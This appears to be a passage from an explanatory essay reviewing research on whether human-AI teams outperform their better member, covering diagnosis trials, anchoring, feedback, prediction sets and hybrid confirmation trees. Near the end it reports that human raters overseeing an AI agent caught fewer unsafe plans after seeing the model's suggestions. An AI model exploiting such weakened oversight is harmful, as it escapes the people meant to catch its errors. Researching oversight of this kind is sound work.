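On the ten-point scale, the average human-AI pair scored 6.4 points higher than the human alone but 2.3 points lower than its better member. So augmentation (outperforming the human alone) was common, but on average there was no complementarity (outperforming both members).

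The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour experiments in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member, which averaged −0.23. But almost 98 percent of the variation between results in that comparison reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

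The type of task accounts for some of the variation. Pairs did worse than their better member when they chose among fixed options, as Alice does (−0.27). They slightly outperformed their better member when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), although that gain could be due to chance.

These averages describe the systems that researchers had tested by mid-2023, few of which used generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and draws on an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. They again found that pairs did better than humans alone (0.53) and worse than their better member (−0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The comparison with the better member comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't report how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to search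 for papers and extract the data, and checked only small samples of the agents' work.

### When the human is the better judge

The results of 0.46 and −0.54 differ partly because the pair was compared with whichever member was better alone, the human in the first case and the AI in the second. Where the AI was better, people improved by 0.74 with its help, more than the 0.46 in the first case, but the pair still did worse than the AI alone. Adding 0.74 and 0.54 suggests that the AI's lead over the human in those experiments was about 1.28, and that people made up a little over half of it.

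But the baseline can't explain why human-AI pairs outperformed the human alone when the human was the stronger member. Deferring to a weaker AI at random would have lowered these people's accuracy on tasks with fixed answers, so they must have been selective about when to defer.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and equally accurate AIs. In the first, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was right 73 percent of the time by itself. A person who sided with the AI in 78 percent of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would also have scored 69 percent. In the second, people classifying images of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which again scored 73 percent by itself. If their mistakes were unrelated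 to the AI's, even choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given only about 95 percent.

This fits the ranking model of Donahue and colleagues, in which gains also extend further when the human is the more accurate partner, though the reasons may differ. In their model, a more accurate human simply makes fewer random errors when picking from the shortlist. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which the model leaves out. The average of −0.54 doesn't test the model's prediction for algorithms that are only slightly better than the human, because it combines small and large leads.

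### Feedback and learning

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice, and never told participants the correct answers. Only 10 of the papers included any experiment with such feedback, and those 10 papers supplied 98 of the 370 results.

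| Pair against the better of the two | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The evidence that feedback matters is weak across all experiments but stronger in those where the AI explained its answers. In those experiments, feedback was associated with an increase of 0.60 (95 percent interval 0 to 0.94), and the data raised the odds that feedback makes a difference by a factor of 21. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people may need to see some well-explained answers turn out wrong before they can use explanations to check the AI.

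However, only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback. The other 74 results with feedback came from experiments without explanations, where feedback made no clear difference. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else may explain the better results in the experiments with feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

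They also looked at three studies that had recorded every answer in order. Participants learned over time to side with a better-performing AI, provided they had useful cues about when it was right. This would bring a pair up to the AI's level. To exceed it, people would also have to learn when to overrule the AI. This might be hard for Alice, since delayed feedback impedes learning and she may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was correct.

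### A test across many tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could add anything to a language model's performance on a wide range of problems. They took 1,886 questions from nine existing collections, covering graduate-level science, fact-finding, long reading passages and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 online participants also answered the questions. The researchers dropped one collection from the main comparison because the model got 98 percent of it right. On 952 test questions from the other eight, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time.

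The first test combined human and model answers with a formula, which used the human answer when the model's confidence was low and the model's answer otherwise. The best version was right 69.3 percent of the time, a gain over the model alone of about four questions out of 952, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, so a perfect formula would have reached about 78 percent. The actual formula couldn't identify those questions because the model's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong. Anchoring can't explain the lack of a clear gain, because the participants never saw the model's answers.

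The second test used 122 questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The model alone scored 37.7 percent, a difference of less than one question.

About eight of the twelve additional correct answers came on questions the model got right. The other four came on questions it got wrong, and could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues take this difference as a sign of over-reliance, but it doesn't show that on its own, because advice helps more when it is right, even for someone who uses it perfectly. If people had mostly abandoned correct answers for the model's wrong ones, their accuracy on the questions it got wrong should have fallen.

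The individual responses provide more direct evidence of anchoring. Participants tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

In a third test, the model split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the reading passages, made no difference in detecting deception, and lowered accuracy by 42 points on graduate-level science. Each figure is based on a small number of questions. All the participants were laypeople, and scientists might have helped more on the science questions.

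### Clinicians with a second list

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 expert internists on 302 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two internists worked on each case, and both first wrote a ranked list of up to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and medical references. The other could also use AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis.

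| | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | Correct diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |
| Clinicians before any help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Clinicians with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |

The paper's abstract compares the 51.7 percent with 36.1 percent for clinicians without AMIE, but the lower figure appears to be the search group's starting score. With AMIE, clinicians added the correct diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, ending with about 156 correct lists. They must therefore have started with about 94, or 31 percent, so they improved by about 20 points rather than 16.

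Clinicians using AMIE were still more than 7 points below AMIE alone. They did not drop more correct diagnoses than the search group, which dropped 12, so AMIE does not seem to have been drawing them away from correct answers. McDuff and colleagues report that clinicians tended to anchor on their own first lists, and suggest that having to write a list before seeing AMIE's suggestions may have made this worse. The clinicians' final lists averaged 7.6 diagnoses, so many had room for more of AMIE's suggestions.

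Part of the gap may instead have arisen because clinicians saw worse suggestions than the list that scored 59.1 percent. They could ask AMIE their own questions, and several said that these could lead it toward inaccurate conclusions.

The AI system AMIE helped clinicians less with choosing the most likely diagnosis. Those who used it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 25.2 percent of cases, barely more often than those who used search.

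### Three reasons for falling short

When a human-AI team does worse than its algorithm alone, the person may anchor on the algorithm's mistakes, reject its good advice, or have nothing to add. We can't determine which from the accuracy of the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the team. Suppose three doctors would each diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly alone, and 79 with help from an algorithm that gets 80 right. Each doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the algorithm's, and keeps it if the two match.

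| | Both right at first | Only the algorithm right | Only the doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | 56 | switches on 22 of 24 | keeps her answer on 1 of 14 |
| Rejects good advice | 56 | switches on 11 of 24 | keeps her answer on 12 of 14 |
| Has nothing to add | 70 | switches on 9 of 10 | no such patients |

The last two columns give two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed for measuring reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) recommends them for studying over- and under-reliance together. The first is how often a person accepts correct advice after a wrong first answer, and the second is how often she keeps a correct first answer despite wrong advice. The anchored doctor's rates are 92 and 7 percent, and those of the doctor who rejects good advice are 46 and 86 percent, while the second rate is undefined for the third doctor.

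Someone who always copies a better algorithm performs exactly as well as it does, so following it too often usually leaves a human-AI pair only slightly worse than the algorithm alone. A large shortfall means that people often overruled the algorithm and were usually wrong when they did. The average of −0.54 where the AI was better is therefore hard to explain by people copying its answers. In the ranking model, a fully anchored Alice does fall well short of the algorithm, but only because she also departs from its order at random.

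*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* points out a related contradiction in the literature. When a team does better than the human but worse than the AI, people seem to have relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who count wrong decisions often find that most came from accepting bad advice, and conclude that people relied on the AI too much. But accepting advice that turns out to be wrong may still have been the best choice at the time.

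The framework instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose the first two doctors disagree with the algorithm about 38 patients. For 10 of them, something the patient said shows that the doctor is right. For the other 28, the algorithm is right about 24 and the doctor about 4, but the available information doesn't show which. The ideal decision-maker would overrule the algorithm only for the first 10. Adding the 56 patients that doctor and algorithm both get right, this gives 56 + 10 + 24 = 90 correct decisions. Either doctor could therefore add at most 10 to the algorithm's 80.

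The framework divides the loss between 90 and 79 into two parts. The anchored doctor followed the algorithm in 35 disagreements, when the ideal number was 28. If she had overruled it in the best three cases, she would have got 83 right. So following it too often lost her 7 correct answers (*reliance loss*), and overruling it in the wrong cases lost her another 4 (*discrimination loss*). The doctor who rejects good advice followed the algorithm in only 13 disagreements. Even if she had chosen the best 13, she would have got about 79.3 right on average, so nearly all of her loss came from following it too rarely. For the third doctor, the ideal score is 80, the same as the algorithm's.

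Amin and colleagues similarly model the benefit of an AI's advice to a person as the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. By the same logic, a pair beats the AI alone only if the person's own information adds more than the penalty takes away. In their model, if the AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does better than the pair.

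### Applying the measurements

Real teams can fall short for more than one reason. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the majority answer of the senior physicians was correct in 23 of 40 cases before they saw the model's output, and the model got all 23 of those cases right too. With the model's help, they got 33 right, still fewer than the model's 36. They rejected its correct answer in four cases and correctly diagnosed one case that it had missed.

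*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomized trial whose results look more like a failure to use good advice than like anchoring. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to a language model scored a median of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. If physicians had anchored on its answers, their scores should have been closer to its own. But the trial compared separate groups and didn't record what each physician thought before using the model, so it can't show how often they rejected correct advice or whether they had anything to add to the model's answers.

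People can also over-rely and under-rely on an AI in the same setting, and an average would hide both. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, reports that people missed opportunities to benefit from the AI 3.9 percent of the time and were misled by it 1.7 percent of the time.

Even a full set of first and final answers doesn't prove anchoring, because the first doctor in the table might have followed the algorithm for other reasons. She might have been afraid to overrule it, or she might not have checked its recommendation. Her private estimates would help to rule out fear, and a record of what she looked at would help to rule out a failure to check.

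All of these measurements depend on when the person records their own answer. If the anchored doctor writes down her diagnosis after seeing the algorithm's, she may repeat the algorithm's mistakes. Most of the 14 patients whom the algorithm got wrong but she would have diagnosed correctly on her own will then look like patients whom both got wrong. She will appear to have little to add, and the hospital may conclude that it doesn't need her.

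## Keeping the human's judgment independent

If Alice writes down her diagnosis before she sees the algorithm's list, the list can't influence what she writes. The hospital has a record of her independent judgment, and she can still change her mind after seeing the list. Whether this improves her final diagnosis depends on what she does when she and the algorithm disagree.

### Judging first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested when to show people an AI's output. In their study, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60 percent or above. Eleven radiologists saw its output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording their own answers, which they could then revise.

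Radiologists who saw the algorithm's output from the start reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 percent for those who made their own judgment first. The flags seem to have caused much of the difference. A finding at 61 percent confidence is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59 percent, but only the first is flagged. Crossing the flagging threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported a finding by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the flags from the start, and by 11 points in the group that judged first. This comparison nearly isolates anchoring, because the flag adds almost no information to the confidence figure already on the screen.

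But the radiologists who judged first made very little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Their final answers were 90 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for the other group and 94 percent for the AI alone.

The researchers also looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, since the reference answers are most reliable there. When the AI was wrong about one of these, radiologists who judged before seeing its output were right 66 percent of the time, and those who saw its output from the start were right 62 percent of the time. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 and 96 percent. If these figures are accurate, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong about more than a third of such findings. With so few radiologists, the 4-point gain could be due to chance.

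Judging first didn't measurably slow the radiologists down. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, though individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

A larger trial also found no advantage in judging a case before consulting the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. The model compared its own analysis with the physician's and criticized both. Graders scored the physicians' diagnoses, their evidence and their proposed next steps.

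| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who judged first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between seeing the AI's analysis first and seeing it second could be chance (95 percent interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The AI was better than the physicians, so being influenced more by it could raise their average score even if they also adopted more of its mistakes.

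Making a judgment before seeing the algorithm's recommendation reduces the algorithm's influence, but it can also make people cling to their first answers. This approach is most likely to help when the human is at least as accurate as the algorithm.

### When the algorithm anchors on the doctor

In the same trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently but didn't fully do so. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first.

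An AI gives a less useful second opinion when it repeats the doctor's own diagnoses. Suppose a doctor lists three diagnoses, all of them wrong. If the AI repeats them, its list has less room for the correct one, and the doctor may take the repetition as confirmation.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how seeing a clinician's reasoning affects a model's accuracy. They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models, in 21 configurations that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points,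 while one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extra reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 with it.

When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often. Some of that gain comes from copying the list, which gives the clinician no new information.

A simple precaution is to record the doctor's answer but withhold it from the model until the model has finished its own list. If the model has to be given the answer earlier, describing the doctor as uncertain seems to help. Lopez and colleagues tested this description on three models, and it recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning while keeping the benefit of expert reasoning.

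### Hiding the order

The algorithm could also show Alice its shortlist in random order. The proof assumes that a fully anchored human knows the algorithm's order and centres her own ranking on it, which makes the pair worse than the algorithm alone. If Alice doesn't know the order, she can judge the options on their merits. In the example with three diagnoses and two equally accurate judges, the pair would then be right 69.3 percent of the time instead of 55.2 percent.

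Shuffling works only if she judges the diagnoses on their merits. If she tends to pick the first one listed, it makes things worse. The algorithm's top two include the correct diagnosis for 91 percent of patients, so someone who always picked the first of a shuffled pair would be right 45.5 percent of the time, compared with the algorithm's 66.5 percent if the pair were left in order. Shuffling also hides the algorithm's ranking, which is useful when the algorithm is more accurate than she is.

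Hiding how a model ranks its answers doesn't seem to stop those answers from influencing people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, groups of three raters were right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent when they saw the candidates. On questions it got right, seeing the candidates raised their accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, even though raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors.

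In some cases, the answer the model preferred was wrong and another listed answer was right. Among raters who chose a listed answer in these cases, only 11 percent picked the right one in a set of questions about deceptive AI behaviour, and 16 percent did in a set about values. Choosing at random from three answers would be right about 33 percent of the time. The raters couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so they may have found its rationale for that answer more convincing, or the same wrong answer may appeal to both people and models.

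The comparison between helped and unhelped raters was not randomized. On some factual questions, the assistant also lacked the web search that the benchmark model had, so worse suggestions may explain part of the drop. Still, an algorithm can evidently influence people through both the content and the order of its list.

### Choosing how many options to show

A shorter list limits the damage from anchoring but is more likely to omit the right answer. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, analyse a related trade-off for an AI shopping assistant. A shopper describes what she wants, the assistant shows *n* products, and she chooses the best. Her payoff is

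value of the chosen product − cost of describing her wishes − search cost × log *n*

The more precisely a shopper describes what she wants, the fewer products she needs to see. If the assistant samples products that might suit her, it can be best to combine a partial description with a list of several products. If the designers can tune how closely the suggestions follow her description, it is best to rely entirely on either description or search, whichever takes less effort.

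In this model, the shopper always recognizes the best product on the list, so extra options only add to her effort. Extra options also give Alice more chances to choose wrongly. The best list for an anchored doctor is therefore probably shorter than the one this kind of calculation would give.

The best length also varies from case to case. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, they chose one burning tile to extinguish. An AI scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and players could choose only tiles whose scores were within a set margin of the best. A margin of 0 leaves the decision to the AI, apart from a little randomness in the procedure, and a margin of 1 leaves it to the player. The map highlighted the available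 tiles but didn't show their scores.

With a margin of about 0.1, players did 29.7 percent better than people playing alone and 2.3 percent better than the AI alone. They achieved complementarity even though the AI was much better than the unaided players. The restriction gives people a real choice only when the AI rates several actions as nearly equal, so their mistakes do little harm, and anything they notice that the AI missed can still help. The researchers picked the best of dozens of margins after seeing the results, which probably inflates the 2.3 percent gain somewhat, and the game was simple.

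### Prediction sets

A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers whose length varies so that it contains the right one with a stated probability. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses past cases to set a cutoff. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses and wants its lists to include the correct diagnosis 95 percent of the time. It looks up the probability the algorithm gave to each patient's correct diagnosis and sorts these from highest to lowest. If the 95th is 8 percent, the algorithm will list, for each new patient, every diagnosis it considers at least 8 percent likely. The list may contain one diagnosis if the case is clear and five if it is confusing.

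The 95 percent figure holds on average, as long as new patients resemble past ones, but it may be wrong for a particular group, such as patients with long lists.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 450 people that compared prediction sets with fixed lists of three answers. Participants identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Both kinds of list included the right answer about equally often, and neither showed how the model ranked the answers. People were more accurate with prediction sets in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with prediction sets and 55.4 percent with lists of three. Accuracy with prediction sets fell to 56.9 percent when the researchers made the sets slightly longer.

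Much of the advantage came from cases where the set contained a single answer, which amounts to a recommendation. So prediction sets seem to help partly by showing people when to follow the model, not only by preserving their independence. People with prediction sets beat both the model and unaided people at identifying objects, but the model alone did better in the other two tasks.

Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found less benefit from prediction sets. On easy images, the sets were no better than showing the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the sets were small.

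There is also no well-defined best way for a person to use a prediction set, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. If the algorithm gives one diagnosis a 70 percent probability and another 10 percent, Alice can weigh those figures against what the patient told her. If it gives her only a set containing both, she knows only that each passed the cutoff.

### A tie-breaker who hasn't seen the advice

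All these methods still rely on people to use the algorithm's output well once they see it. The *hybrid confirmation tree* avoids this by having a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in 10 datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, rearrest and other subjects. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without help. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

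The advantage came from cases where a person and the AI initially disagreed, which were about 34 out of 100. The AI was right in 21 of those. The next table applies each method's average rates to those cases.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | adopts it in 34% | rejects it in 80% | 17.5 |
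| A second person, without advice | agrees with the AI in 71% | disagrees with it in 47% | 21.0 |
| Nobody, because the AI's answer stands | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |

Advised people mostly stuck with their own answers here, so they did not follow the AI too much. They were also much better than the tie-breakers at rejecting wrong advice. They did worse overall because the AI was usually right when they disagreed with it. On the rounded averages in the last row, the tree only matches the AI alone. The tree is a better way to involve people than giving them advice, but it does not reliably achieve complementarity.

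### What better advice-taking would require

The researchers explain the difference with a model from signal detection theory, which studies how well people tell a signal from noise. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the AI. The hit rate (HR) is how often someone adopts correct advice that contradicts her, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often she adopts wrong advice that does. If everyone's errors are unrelated, the accuracies are:

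advised person = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *h*)*a* × HR

tree = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*a* × *h*

The three terms cover cases where both are initially right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. Suppose Alice is right for 70 percent of patients and the AI for 80 percent, and she responds to advice at the average rates, HR = 0.34 and FAR = 0.20. With advice, she is right 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.34 = 75.4 percent of the time. A tree with a second doctor as good as Alice is right 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 82.6 percent of the time.

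The model then separates two reasons for Alice's poor result. Her *discrimination* is how well she tells good advice from bad, and her *response bias* is her general reluctance to take any:

discrimination = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR)

response bias = −½ × [*z*(HR) + *z*(FAR)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Alice's discrimination is a low 0.43, and her response bias of 0.63 means she is reluctant to accept advice. Without that reluctance, her accuracy would rise to 78.2 percent. With the best possible bias, which would have her accept nearly all advice, it would reach 80.4 percent. To match the tree, she would also have to get better at recognizing wrong advice.

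But the 82.6 percent is optimistic, because the same cases tend to be hard for both people and AI systems. In the real data, tie-breakers were right in 71 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong. At those rates, Alice's tree would be right 79.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

The tree also needs more people. It required a tie-breaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, so 100 patients would need 122 to 149 human judgments instead of 100. Some of its advantage may come from the extra person. A hospital can limit the expense by using its best doctors only as tie-breakers. When the first person was in the weakest third of a dataset and the tie-breaker in the strongest, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points.

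### Merging the lists

A tie-breaker is less useful when a question has many possible answers, because three judges may give three different diagnoses. A formula can merge ranked lists instead. Suppose first place earns three points, second place two and third place one. If Alice's list is A, B, C and the algorithm's is D, B, E, then B wins with four points, although neither list has it first.

In *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, an earlier version of their study of online diagnoses, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024) found that mixed groups of physicians and language models were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. This held across medical specialties and levels of experience. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical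 diagnoses*, groups of models alone outperformed 85 percent of the physicians on average, and groups with several physicians and several models did best.

Merging uses Alice's judgment before anything can influence it. If she later sees the merged list and accepts its first diagnosis, her anchoring does no harm, because the list already includes her judgment. But the hospital needs at least one full diagnosis from a physician for every patient, and several for the best results. The study also used written cases, in which somebody had already collected the relevant facts.

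Independent human judgment doesn't guarantee a gain, even when a formula combines it with a model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested rules that chose between a human group's answer and a model's, mostly according to how confident each was. A rule that always chose the right answer when either had it would have added more than 10 points. Over 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the group or the model alone, because confidence was too poor a guide to which was right.

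### Leaving the decision to the algorithm

Sometimes the algorithm is so much better that people can't improve on it however carefully they work together. The tree gives a simple test. It overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so with unrelated errors it beats the AI exactly when

(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*))² > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

Two doctors who are each right 70 percent of the time can improve on an AI with an accuracy of up to 84.5 percent. To improve on an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, each doctor must be right more than 81.3 percent of the time, and more often still if the doctors make some of the same errors as the AI.

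One of the ten datasets is far outside this range. In it, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were 51 percent accurate, while the AI was 87 percent accurate. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of only 69.5 percent. People who received the AI's advice would have been more accurate if they had accepted much more of it, and an organization that wanted only accuracy would have used the AI alone.

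Accountability may matter as well as accuracy. An algorithm can't be held accountable for a decision, as *Beyond AI advice* also notes, but that doesn't mean a person should review every case. A doctor who approves whatever the software recommends takes the blame for decisions she doesn't really make. It might be fairer to hold the hospital responsible for choosing the software and monitoring its results.

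Another objection is that a high average can hide rare but terrible mistakes. Suppose that involving Alice adds two ordinary errors per 100 patients but prevents one disaster per 1,000. The hospital would accept 20 ordinary errors for each disaster prevented, which is worthwhile if a disaster is more than 20 times as bad as an ordinary error.

A person overseeing an algorithm has to catch its disastrous errors, and seeing its answer first may keep them from doing so. When the raters in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* judged detailed plans by an AI agent, they recognized 89.7 percent of the unsafe ones without help, but 81.2 percent after seeing the model's shuffled suggestions. Cresswell and colleagues likewise found that people who saw a model's prediction sets tended to do worse than people who didn't on the kinds of objects the model was bad at recognizing, such as bandages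 or batteries. A hospital that keeps doctors involved to catch rare failures should have them look for those failures before they see the algorithm's output.

The remaining objection is that people lose skills they don't use. *Beyond AI advice* cites mixed evidence on this, largely from outside medicine. People who rely on GPS learn their surroundings more slowly and less accurately, and some early studies in education find that students learn less when they rely too heavily on AI. Other studies find benefits when people use AI only some of the time or try to solve the problem themselves first.

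Full automation would presumably worsen the loss of skill. It would also remove the unaided diagnoses that could show whether doctors can still improve on the algorithm. A hospital could reduce both problems by having doctors diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the algorithm's answer, even if the algorithm decides the rest.
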